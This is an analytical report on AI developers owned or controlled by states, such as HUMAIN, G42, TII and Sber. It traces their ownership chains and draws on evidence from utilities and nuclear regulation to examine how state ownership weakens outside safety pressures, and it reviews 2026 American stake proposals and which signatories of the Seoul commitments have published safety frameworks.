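# Governing frontier AI developers that are owned by states

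## Which AI developers do governments own?

HUMAIN is a Saudi Arabian company that builds data centres, sells computing power and trains AI models, including an Arabic-language model called ALLaM. The Saudi government owns it through two bodies. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), which invests the state's money, holds 51%. Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, has held the other 49% since 1 November 2026, when the two announced that their deal had closed. According to *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (Arab News, 2026), they had agreed on the deal a year earlier, and Aramco is to put in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026. Aramco will also hand over AI and computing assets, according to the press release reprinted in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026).

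HUMAIN's ownership is split 51 to 49 between PIF and Aramco, but the Saudi government is behind both shareholders, so neither is an independent check on the other. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is prime minister and also chairs PIF (PIF, *HRH Crown Prince Announces Completion of the Transfer*, 2023). The same announcement reports that the state transferred 4% of Aramco's shares to a company that PIF wholly owns. The state kept a large majority of the rest. HUMAIN is preparing to sell shares to the public but has set no date, and PIF would have to give up much of its stake before anyone else had a say in the company.

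Several other governments own AI developers, including those of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Russia and China. People outside those governments may use the models, sell chips to the developers or be affected if a model does harm. To judge whether a developer handles safety well, they need to know who can give it orders.

### What counts as ownership and control

A state-owned developer is a government-controlled organisation that trains large AI models. The government can control it directly or through a fund or another state company. A sovereign wealth fund, such as PIF, is an investment fund that a government owns. A state-owned enterprise, such as Aramco, is a company that a government controls, usually through a majority of the votes. The ownership chain is the full line of entities between a developer and the officials who ultimately control it. HUMAIN's chain is short and public,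 but some others pass through holding companies that publish almost nothing.

Control is harder to define than ownership, but accountants have a usable test for it, which Presight AI, a listed data company in Abu Dhabi, sets out in its accounts for 2025. An investor controls a company if it has power over the company, stands to gain or lose from the company's performance, and can use its power to affect those gains or losses. A minority of the votes is enough if it gives the investor the practical ability to direct the company alone. That depends on how widely the other votes are spread and on any contractual rights the investor has.

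Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model can stop being frontier AI within a year. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks, such as helping someone build biological weapons, and for acting on the results.

### The main developers and their owners

Some state-owned developers have no shareholders because they are government research bodies. The emirate of Abu Dhabi has two. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models, and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the government founded in 2019, makes K2 Think. Both developers' latest models rank near the top of an index reported in Middle East AI News's *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. Qatar has a national model, Fanar, with a third version due in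 December 2026. Oman is expanding its own national model, Mu'een, through a ministry.

HUMAIN, by contrast, is a company that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) set up to make money. A May 2025 press release filed with the US register of foreign agents, *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (FARA, 2025), describes it as "a PIF-owned company".

Russia's finance ministry holds 50% plus one share of Sber, the country's largest bank, and private investors trade the rest on the stock exchange. Sber's AI division trains the GigaChat models on the bank's own supercomputer. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) describes a new Russian law that also gives the state control over domestic models, whoever owns them.

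China has two more kinds of state-owned developer. The first is the central state enterprise, a large company owned by the national government and supervised by a government commission. For example, China Telecom's research arm, TeleAI, trains a family of models called TeleChat. The second is the research institute that depends on government funding, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which makes the Intern models. Most of the Chinese models that foreigners use come from private companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, though the state may have influence over them.

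A government can also pay for a model without owning the developer. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*, South Korea and Japan mainly take this approach, with the Korean programme supporting LG, SK Telecom and Naver, and the Japanese one supporting firms such as SoftBank and NTT. India's Sarvam has a similar arrangement. The table leaves out these developers because they are private.

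G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group that works with MBZUAI on the Arabic model Jais. It is hard to establish who controls G42. The clearest public statement of who owns it is in an American securities filing about vTv Therapeutics, a drug company in which G42 invested.

| Form of control | Developer | Owner and share held | Latest model identified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government research institute | TII, Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi government; no shares | Falcon H1 | Middle East AI News |
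| Government-founded university | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi government; no shares | K2 Think V2 | Middle East AI News; MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| Fund-held company | HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% | ALLaM | Abdel Azim |
| Listed company with a state majority | Sber, Russia | Finance ministry, 50% plus one share | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | Model: Middle East AI News; share: general public record |
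| Central state enterprise | China Telecom (TeleAI) | Central government, majority through a state parent company | TeleChat series | General public record |
| State-funded laboratory | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed; no shares | Intern series | General public record |
| Control hard to establish | G42, Abu Dhabi | Royal Group, a majority in about 2022; Mubadala, size undisclosed | Jais 2, with MBZUAI | vTv Therapeutics |

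### The ownership chain of G42

G42 had to explain itself in the vTv filing because American law makes large shareholders of listed companies identify who stands behind them. The filing dates from about 2022. Read from the bottom of the chain upwards, it gives these links:

1. G42 Investments AI Holding RSC Ltd holds the vTv shares.
2. Group 42 Holding Ltd, the parent company of the G42 group, owns all of G42 Investments.
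3. RGH1 Investment SPV RSC Ltd, or "Royal Group" for short, is the majority shareholder of Group 42 and controls it.
4. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the ultimate beneficial owner of Royal Group, meaning the person who finally enjoys the benefits of owning it.

The ownership chain therefore ends with an individual rather than a ministry, but he also holds public office. The government's Abu Dhabi Media Office calls him Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of G42, and Fortune (2024) described him as the UAE's national security adviser. He is also a brother of the country's president. The filing does not show whether he holds Royal Group for himself, for the ruling family or in some sense for the state. These may not be fully distinct in a monarchy where the family governs.

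The size of each investor's share in G42 is also hard to establish. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, took a stake in 2020 and gave G42 two technology companies as part of the deal. The Emirati radio station Hit 96.7 noted at the time that Mubadala did not disclose the size of its stake. Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, paid $800 million for a share in 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. G42 rarely publishes figures for investments in its equity, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. The same article reports that Mubadala had announced a $2 billion investment in a Silver Lake fund only a few months before Silver Lake bought into G42, which makes it harder to count Silver Lake's stake as purely American.

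The vTv filing came after the Mubadala and Silver Lake deals but before Microsoft's, so it can't show whether Royal Group still owns more than half of G42. The size of Mubadala's stake is not public, nor is any agreement among the shareholders.

The board's membership is limited evidence of state control. At the end of 2025 the directors included Khaldoon Al Mubarak and Jassem Al Zaabi. According to Silver Lake's announcement of its own investment, Al Mubarak ran Mubadala and Al Zaabi chaired Abu Dhabi's finance department. Brad Smith of Microsoft and Egon Durban of Silver Lake were also directors. It seems fair to treat G42 as state-controlled in practice, because the Deputy Ruler chairs the board and senior officials from the state's fund and finance department sit on it, but formal state ownership remains unproven.

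### Minority holdings

Governments also own small stakes in developers they don't control, including some of the leading American ones. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. MGX and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman were among the investors in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that December. The Qatari fund and Singapore's GIC invested in Anthropic in September 2025. More such investments may follow. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that MGX has raised $49 billion through a fund for AI, and the company is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets.

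It is also unclear who controls MGX. MEED, a Middle East business publication, calls it an Abu Dhabi fund, while minority-party staff of the US Senate Banking Committee call it a firm "owned and controlled" by Sheikh Tahnoon. The staff had a political reason to stress his personal role because they were writing about MGX's business with the Trump family, but both descriptions may be true.

The accounting test shows why a minority holding is different from control. A fund with a few per cent of OpenAI gains if the company does well, but it usually has no power to direct the company. It can't choose the board by itself, order a model's release or insist on a safety test. Microsoft owns shares in G42 and has its president on the board, but nobody supposes that it runs G42. Even Aramco's 49% of HUMAIN leaves the other shareholder with a majority.

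A small stake can still bring influence. A developer that expects to need more money next year has a reason to keep its investors happy, and investors can bargain for information or a board seat. These agreements are mostly private, so an outsider who sees a sovereign fund on a list of shareholders learns little about what the fund can ask for.

In China, state investment often comes from city governments. Investment companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought shares in Z.ai, the Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu, in early 2025. Local governments also hold shares in many other Chinese technology companies, partly to attract jobs. If several public investors in one developer voted together, they might come close to controlling it, and outsiders would have trouble recognizing this from the size of each stake.

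A government can also hold a special share, often called a golden share, which carries more rights than its size would normally give. These usually include a veto over certain decisions or a right to appoint a director. ByteDance, for example, makes the Doubao models as well as TikTok, and in 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of three board seats. A veto lets a government block decisions but not run the company day to day, although managers who know about the veto may avoid decisions that would trigger it. The same distinction between blocking decisions and running the company would apply to the stakes that some American politicians have proposed for their own government.

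### The Counterpoint index, and why governments build models

Governments and analysts mostly discuss these projects under the name "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls for itself. In the summer of 2026, the market research firm Counterpoint Research ranked more than 170 such models. *Middle East Leads Sovereign AI LLM Race in H1 2026* (Einstein, 2026) announced the ranking, which put Falcon H1 first. Counterpoint Research's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026) lists the 19 variables behind the ranking in four groups: who owns the model, whether the developer built it from scratch, how well it handles local languages and how widely people use it. The ranking uses the United States and China only as points of comparison.

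A high rank therefore means that a country owns its model and has put it to use. Government ownership itself raises the score. None of the four groups measures safety or raw capability, so Falcon's first place is not evidence about either.

56% of the models are adapted, meaning that their developers took an open-weight model that someone else had published and trained it further on local material. An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), anyone can download. Adapted models make up nearly 80% of the activity in Africa and Central Asia, while 59% of the models in Western Europe are original.

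The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps a separate index of government-backed projects, with similar numbers. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by the newsletter writer consensusdrift, examined an earlier edition and found that 23 of the 40 model projects that disclosed their method (about 58%) used an existing base model for at least some of their work. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that projects built from scratch had reached a new high of about 40% by mid-2026. The agreement between the two indices is encouraging but inexact, because one counts models and the other counts projects.

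Adaptation matters for safety because part of the model's behaviour comes from a company the government doesn't own. Three-fifths of the foreign base models in the CNAS index are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. Alibaba's Qwen and other Chinese models have started to appear since 2025, in six countries so far. A ministry that adapts Llama can test the result, but it had no part in choosing the original training data.

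CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts governments' motives for owning AI developers into national interest (security and the economy), control over sensitive data and infrastructure, and soft power. Fear of losing access to foreign providers has become prominent. CNAS found that this fear is leading more countries to train models from scratch, and Counterpoint's analysts cited a recent restriction on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a sign that the risk is growing.

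Gulf states also plan to earn income from AI after oil. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told a Dubai conference that the UAE could export intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). HUMAIN similarly aims to become one of the world's leading AI exporters. Developers with this plan need to win foreign customers, some of whom may ask about safety.

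Owning a model has not brought independence in hardware. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *"세계 각국 소버린 AI, 엔비디아에 종속"…한국은 예외?*, cites the Counterpoint report's figure that 92.4% of sovereign models are trained or run on chips from the American company Nvidia.

### How far behind these models are

The state-owned models in the two indices are well behind the leading models at the end of 2026. CNAS says that all the from-scratch models it tracks "lag far behind the frontier of capabilities". About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of the 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, a model from the private Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sber's GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, which Counterpoint identifies as the largest sovereign model in Central and Eastern Europe, has 702 billion, a quarter of Kimi K3's total.

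Parameter counts are a rough guide to capability, because a small recent model can beat a large old one. In January 2026, TII claimed that its largest Arabic Falcon H1 model, with 34 billion parameters, scored above Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, each about twice its size, on an Arabic leaderboard. Those two models came out in 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far Falcon H1 is behind the models of late 2026. Neither index ranks Chinese state developers, so the gap for TeleAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory has to be judged separately.

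By the usual definition, then, none of the from-scratch models that CNAS tracks is frontier AI. But their developers still need safety practices now.

One reason is that several of these developers publish their weights. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't recall it or stop them from training its safeguards away, so any testing has to come before release. Abu Dhabi seems committed to publishing weights. When G42 joined Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, Peng Xiao said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

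The public also uses the models daily. Falcon H1 runs inside TAMM, the app Abu Dhabi's residents use to deal with their government. Even a weak model can do harm there by giving wrong advice about a permit or exposing someone's records, and residents can't switch to another provider of government services. Smaller models can also do useful work. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a national model below the frontier, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's models.

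The gap may shrink, because the owners are buying a lot of computing power. Infrastructure made up 80% of the new projects that CNAS counted in the first half of 2026. HUMAIN plans to have 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Much of that will probably go to paying customers, and building a leading model takes more than chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still finds advanced models and large-scale computing concentrated in a few countries. But a government that owns both the data centres and the developer can shift more of the capacity to training, and it could decide to do so before outsiders have worked out how to check the results.

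## Why does state ownership change the safety problem?

Safety testing costs an AI developer money and can delay a release. A private developer has reason to test anyway, because regulators, courts, shareholders, lenders, insurers, journalists and its own staff can punish carelessness. Several of these pressures weaken when a government owns the developer, especially if the same government also regulates it and buys its models. But a government may care about harms that a private owner could ignore, and it can stop a project without anyone else's approval.

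### Regulators

A government that owns a developer wants it to succeed. If the government also decides whether the developer's models are safe enough to release, it has a conflict of interest, because strict enforcement would hurt its investment. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, therefore advises governments to keep the roles of owner and regulator separate.

Conflicts between owning AI developers and regulating them are easy to find in the Gulf. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both G42 and the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. The Saudi Data and AI Authority enforces the kingdom's data protection law, and it developed ALLaM before HUMAIN took the model over. These governments are also important customers. Abu Dhabi, for example, runs Falcon in its public services app. Unlike a private customer, an official who refused to buy a model because of worries about it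 would be rejecting the state's own product.

The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power, because the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors until Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. But according to Rothwell's *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (1992), accidents and rapid change in the industry overwhelmed the new safety regulator's staff. The same could easily happen to an AI regulator.

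There is some evidence that tougher licensing made the reactors safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors that waited longer for an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after many statistical controls. The longer waits were not assigned at random, though, so the reactors may have differed in other ways. Private utilities also owned most of them, so this is evidence about a regulator that promotes an industry rather than one that owns it.

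### Shareholders, lenders and insurers

Shareholders can punish a company by selling their shares. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) cites research showing that a private firm's losses in market share and share value after a violation can exceed the official penalty. HUMAIN has no outside shareholders, and a government research institute has no shares at all. Sber does have private shareholders, but they can't outvote the finance ministry.

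Lenders normally consider whether a company will survive long enough to repay them. If they expect the government to rescue it, they can consider the government's credit instead and worry less about how the company's managers handle risk.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" in the late 1970s, after studying socialist firms that lost money year after year without closing. A company has a soft budget constraint if its managers expect someone else, usually the state, to cover its losses, whereas a company with a hard budget constraint must eventually close if it spends more than it earns. The state can help through subsidies, tax relief, cheap loans or higher official prices. The expectation of a rescue matters more than the rescue itself, because it changes what managers do beforehand.

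A government may find it hard to refuse a developer it owns more money. Suppose a state fund has spent $2 billion on a model that will be worth $1 billion, and finishing it takes another $0.5 billion. Stopping means a loss of $2 billion, while finishing cuts the loss to $1.5 billion. The fund pays, although it would not have started the project if it had known the full cost. Managers who foresee this have less reason to avoid the overrun.

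For the same reason, fines deter state-owned developers less. If skipping a safety test saves a developer $10 million but brings a 10% chance of a $200 million fine, the expected fine is $20 million, so a private company would do better to run the test. If a state-owned developer's managers expect the state to refund three-quarters of any fine, the expected cost falls to $5 million and skipping the test becomes profitable. Managers also care about their careers, so a government could still deter unsafe choices by dismissing managers instead of fining the company.

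Insurers put a price on risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how the American nuclear industry's mutual insurer uses an industry body's inspections when setting premiums, so badly run plants pay more. Governments often carry their own risks instead of buying insurance, which leaves no insurer to inspect their operations or quote a price. But state-owned companies can buy insurance, as state-owned airlines do on the international market.

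### Journalists and staff

Journalists can embarrass a developer, and whistleblowers can give them information. This works best when neither depends on the developer's owner. Russia and China control most of their domestic news media, and journalists in Saudi Arabia and the UAE risk prison for criticising the government. Foreign reporters can still investigate, but they need insiders who will talk.

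An employee of a private American developer can take a complaint to an agency or a newspaper that doesn't answer to the company, but an engineer at a state-owned developer might break a secrecy law by doing the same. Many engineers in the Gulf are foreigners, who often depend on their employer for permission to live there.

### Lawsuits and sovereign immunity

People can sue a private developer that harms them, but a state-owned developer may be able to claim sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not hear lawsuits against another country's government. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 sets out the rule and its exceptions.

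The Act protects foreign governments and also companies in which they directly own most of the shares. The Supreme Court held in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) that owning a company through another company is not enough. Sber would probably qualify, because Russia's finance ministry holds its majority directly. HUMAIN is less certain to qualify, because the Saudi state owns it through PIF. A developer that fails the ownership test can still claim to be an "organ" of the state, as a government research institute such as TII probably would.

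The most important exception is for commercial activity. It removes immunity when a claim rests on any of the following:

1. commercial activity that the foreign state carries on in the United States;
2. an act in the United States connected with the state's commercial activity elsewhere;
3. an act abroad, connected with commercial activity abroad, that has a direct effect in the United States.

Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at its nature and ignoring its purpose. Selling access to a model is therefore commercial even if a government does it for national prestige, because private companies sell access too. An American business that pays for a state-owned developer's model and loses money in the United States because of a fault in it has a reasonable chance of having its case heard.

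Other victims would find it harder to sue. Carol Sachs, a Californian, bought a European rail pass from an American travel agent and lost both legs in an accident at an Austrian station. In *OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015), the Supreme Court held that Austria's state railway was immune because her claim was based on what happened in Austria, not on the sale of the pass. A state-owned developer could likewise argue that a claim about careless training concerns work done in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

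The victim would then have to show a direct effect in the United States. That is difficult if a criminal downloaded a free model, trained away its safeguards and used it in an attack, because the criminal's choices come between the developer's act and the harm. The developer might also argue that giving away a model is not commercial, although private companies do it too. No court seems to have decided such a case about an AI model.

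Someone harmed outside the United States, such as an Abu Dhabi resident who gets dangerous advice from a government app, usually has to sue at home, in courts that the same government set up. Even a claimant who wins in an American court can have trouble collecting the money, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act shields much of a foreign state's property from seizure, though it protects a state company's commercial assets less.

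### The case for a state owner

Private ownership has serious safety problems of its own. A private developer has to keep raising money, and it may lose customers if a rival releases first. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a catastrophe that caused a trillion dollars in damage would cost them only the value of the company.

If an AI disaster happened on its own territory, a government would have to treat the injured and repair the damage, whoever owned the model. In principle, this gives it a stronger reason than any private shareholder to prevent such a disaster. That reason is much weaker for harm abroad, which is what most outsiders worry about.

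A state owner can also act sooner than a regulator. A regulator needs legal grounds and evidence, and the company may withhold the evidence or fight the order in court. An owner can ask for the test results and tell the managers to stop. The soft budget constraint even helps here, because a developer that the state will rescue can survive missing a release date.

Something like this happened at EDF, the French electricity company, when the state owned about 84% of it. EDF found cracks in the pipes of a reactor in late 2021 and shut down about a dozen reactors for checks and repairs over the following months, during a European energy crisis. It lost €17.9 billion in 2022, partly because of the shutdowns, and the government later bought the remaining shares. A private company might have struggled to survive such a loss. But EDF also faced an independent nuclear regulator, so state ownership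 wasn't the only reason it shut the reactors down.

Private owners can capture regulators too. *Power Play*, on political spending by American electricity companies, reports that prosecutors charged FirstEnergy with bribing Ohio politicians. The company allegedly wanted a friendly lobbyist to head the state's utility regulator and a law to bail out its nuclear plants.

In democracies, voters and public auditors can hold the state to account as an owner. France's Court of Audit, for example, publishes critical reports on EDF. But voters don't always want caution. *Private Implementation of Public Policy*, which examines California's water utilities, argues that governments find it easier to pursue unpopular conservation policies through private firms, because politicians then avoid the blame. Suspending a popular state-owned chatbot could also be unpopular.

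### Evidence from power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro tested whether American regulators treat public and private owners alike, using two laws that apply to both and services that both provide. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied the 4,277 water utilities that served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

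They then used regressions to compare public and private facilities, controlling for factors including earlier violations, the county's wealth, the state and the year. The air pollution model also controlled for whether a facility was a major polluter, and the water model for the source of the water.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
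| Air: any violation during the year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Air: serious ("high-priority") violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water: failures of testing and reporting | 29% more | Yes |
| Air: any punishment after a violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Air: a financial penalty after a violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

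The percentages are relative to a low base. For example, the 20% increase in serious air violations means the chance of one in a given year rises by only about one percentage point.

Failures to test and report are probably the best guide to how managers behave, because a water utility can exceed a health limit through bad luck with its water source. They also matter most to outsiders. If public managers are more likely than private ones to miss tests or report late even when the law requires both, outsiders should be careful about relying on a state-owned developer's voluntary reports.

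Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by the incentives of managers and regulators. A public manager must win political support for the money to comply, while a private firm can more easily pass the cost on to customers. The regulator gains little by fining a public body, since taxpayers or customers end up paying, and it can rarely threaten closure. The Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy, for example. Public bodies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over its Tellico Dam, it got an exemption from Congress.

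The study's regressions can't control for every difference between public and private facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air sample to all polluters that report to the federal government, public ones still violated more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in a 2008 study of water systems that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro find several differences in those results.

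Towns and counties owned most of the public facilities, while federal and state officials regulated them. The regulators seem to have gone easier on other governments even though they had no stake in the facilities. A regulator that answers to the owner should be at least as lenient, but this is an inference from the study and not one of its findings.

### Evidence from nuclear reactors

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the buyers had to compete in electricity markets. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money.

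Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the sold and unsold reactors over the same years. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman reports that the sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions. Their workers also received less radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Other researchers had found that output at the sold reactors rose by 10 percentage points, so the safety improvements don't seem to have come from running the reactors less.

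Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe event can shut a reactor for months, and a competitive owner loses more profit from the shutdown than a utility with guaranteed prices does.

The result may be weaker than it first seemed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The safest reading is that the sales did not make the reactors less safe and may have made them safer.

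The sellers were investor-owned utilities, not governments (Karney 2019, *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*), so Hausman's study doesn't compare state and private ownership. It is more useful as a test of guaranteed prices, which resemble a soft budget constraint because someone else covers the costs. It modestly supports the idea that owners take at least as much care when they bear their own losses.

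Hausman also stresses that the explanation depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an unsafe event might cost the owner very little. A state-owned developer may have neither a hard budget nor a regulator willing to shut it down. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the study uses small events as a substitute, and AI researchers will have to do the same.

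### Authoritarian owners

Both studies come from a country with independent courts and elected legislatures, so only some of their lessons apply to Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Russia or China.

State-owned AI developers probably don't share public utilities' difficulty in paying for compliance. An American town has to persuade voters to accept higher water bills, but a Gulf developer backed by oil money could pay for excellent safety testing if its owner wanted it. Appeals to courts and legislatures also matter less, because a well-connected developer can go straight to the ruler.

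The regulator's reluctance to punish probably carries over in a stronger form. An official in Riyadh who fined HUMAIN would be fining a company whose main shareholder is chaired by the prime minister. Authoritarian governments do regulate AI. China, for instance, requires a security assessment before a developer offers a chatbot to the public. But the government chooses what to check for, and the Chinese rules give a lot of weight to political content.

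An authoritarian ruler can order a state-owned developer to halt faster than an elected government can, but only after hearing about the problem, and subordinates who fear the ruler may keep quiet. The Soviet state designed, ran and regulated its own reactors. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant saw that lowering the control rods could briefly raise a reactor's power instead of cutting it. The state had not fixed the design by 1986, when the same effect contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

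### The American proposals of 2026

In June and July 2026, the idea of government stakes in AI companies reached American politics. President Trump told reporters on 5 June that the plan would make the American public "a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). White House officials had reportedly discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year. The government already owned 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed for the AI plan.

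Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further by imposing a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares to a new sovereign wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would pay dividends to the public and help finance housing and other needs. Sanders told NPR that the bill would give the public a say in regulating AI as well as a share of the profits (Handel, Harland-Dunaway and Summers, *Sen. Sanders wants Americans to have a say — and stake*, 2026). Altman met Sanders and backed public ownership in general but not the 50% figure (Cappelletti and Kim, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, 2026).

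OpenAI's own figure, 5%, became public in July. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes a plan for each leading American developer to put that share of its stock into a government fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion. The deal would probably need an act of Congress. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was "sitting it out".

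The proposals seem to have stalled. The campaign group MoveOn has asked Congress to pass Sanders's bill in its petition *Tell Congress*, but there is no public sign of a vote on it, or of a signed deal between the government and any of the companies. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Sanders's version would create an owner-regulator conflict. MoveOn cites an estimate that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. If a safety rule lowered the companies' value by a tenth, the fund would lose about $700 billion, and households might receive smaller payments. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026), an opinion piece against the bill, raises a good objection that the government would then have a reason to make sure the companies never fail, which amounts to a soft budget constraint.

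It is less clear whether a passive 5% stake would do the same. If OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, the government would lose about $4.3 billion, which is small next to the federal budget. The government also already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, and few people think this tax stops it from regulating them.

However, a stake differs from a tax in ways that could matter. The tax applies to every company, but the stake would cover only a few leading developers, giving officials a reason to favour them over newcomers. Share prices also react within minutes, so everyone could see how much a safety decision had reduced the stake's value. A yearly dividend would give millions of voters a reason to complain about that loss.

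The 5% plan created a conflict of interest before anyone signed anything. While OpenAI was discussing the gift of shares, the White House was asking it to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. No public evidence shows that the two were connected. But when a company offers shares to the government that is reviewing its product, outsiders can't easily tell whether a later approval reflects the test results or the gift.

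Making the government's stake passive would solve only part of the problem. When the US government bought into Intel, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Similar terms at OpenAI would stop officials from running the company as shareholders, but those officials could still regulate it leniently.

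## What do state-owned developers disclose about safety?

In May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish rules for keeping their most advanced models from causing severe harm. Two of the 16, the research institute TII and the technology group G42, are in Abu Dhabi. State-owned developers face less outside pressure than private ones, so outsiders depend more on what they choose to publish. Outsiders can compare those publications with the 2024 promises.

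### What the signatories promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments are voluntary, and no court enforces them. *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024) reported that TII and G42 had signed alongside the leading American companies. The UK government stressed in its press release that developers from China and the UAE had joined.

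AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text. For their frontier models, the signatories agreed to:

1. assess the risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
3. explain which safeguards will keep the risks below those thresholds;
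4. refuse to develop or release a model at all if no safeguards can do so.

They also agreed to assign named roles and enough resources to this work, to be open about how they carry it out, and to explain what part outsiders play in checking it. They had to show all this by publishing a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025.

Two parts of the text work badly for state-owned developers. One concerns the "home government", meaning the government of the country where a developer has its headquarters. Signatories should take its advice on their thresholds, where appropriate, and may give it details too sensitive to publish. Google's home government doesn't own Google, but TII's is the government of the UAE, whose president also rules Abu Dhabi, the emirate that owns TII. TII could therefore share its most important test results only with its owner and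 still keep its promise.

The promises define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. TII's Falcon models are well below that level, so TII could argue that most of the promises don't apply to it yet. G42's models aren't at the frontier either, but G42 still published a framework.

### Who published a framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of signatories and their frameworks. Four more developers joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed this record:

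| Signatories | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published no framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, TII, Zhipu AI |
| Four that joined later | Magic, Nvidia | None | 01.AI, MiniMax |

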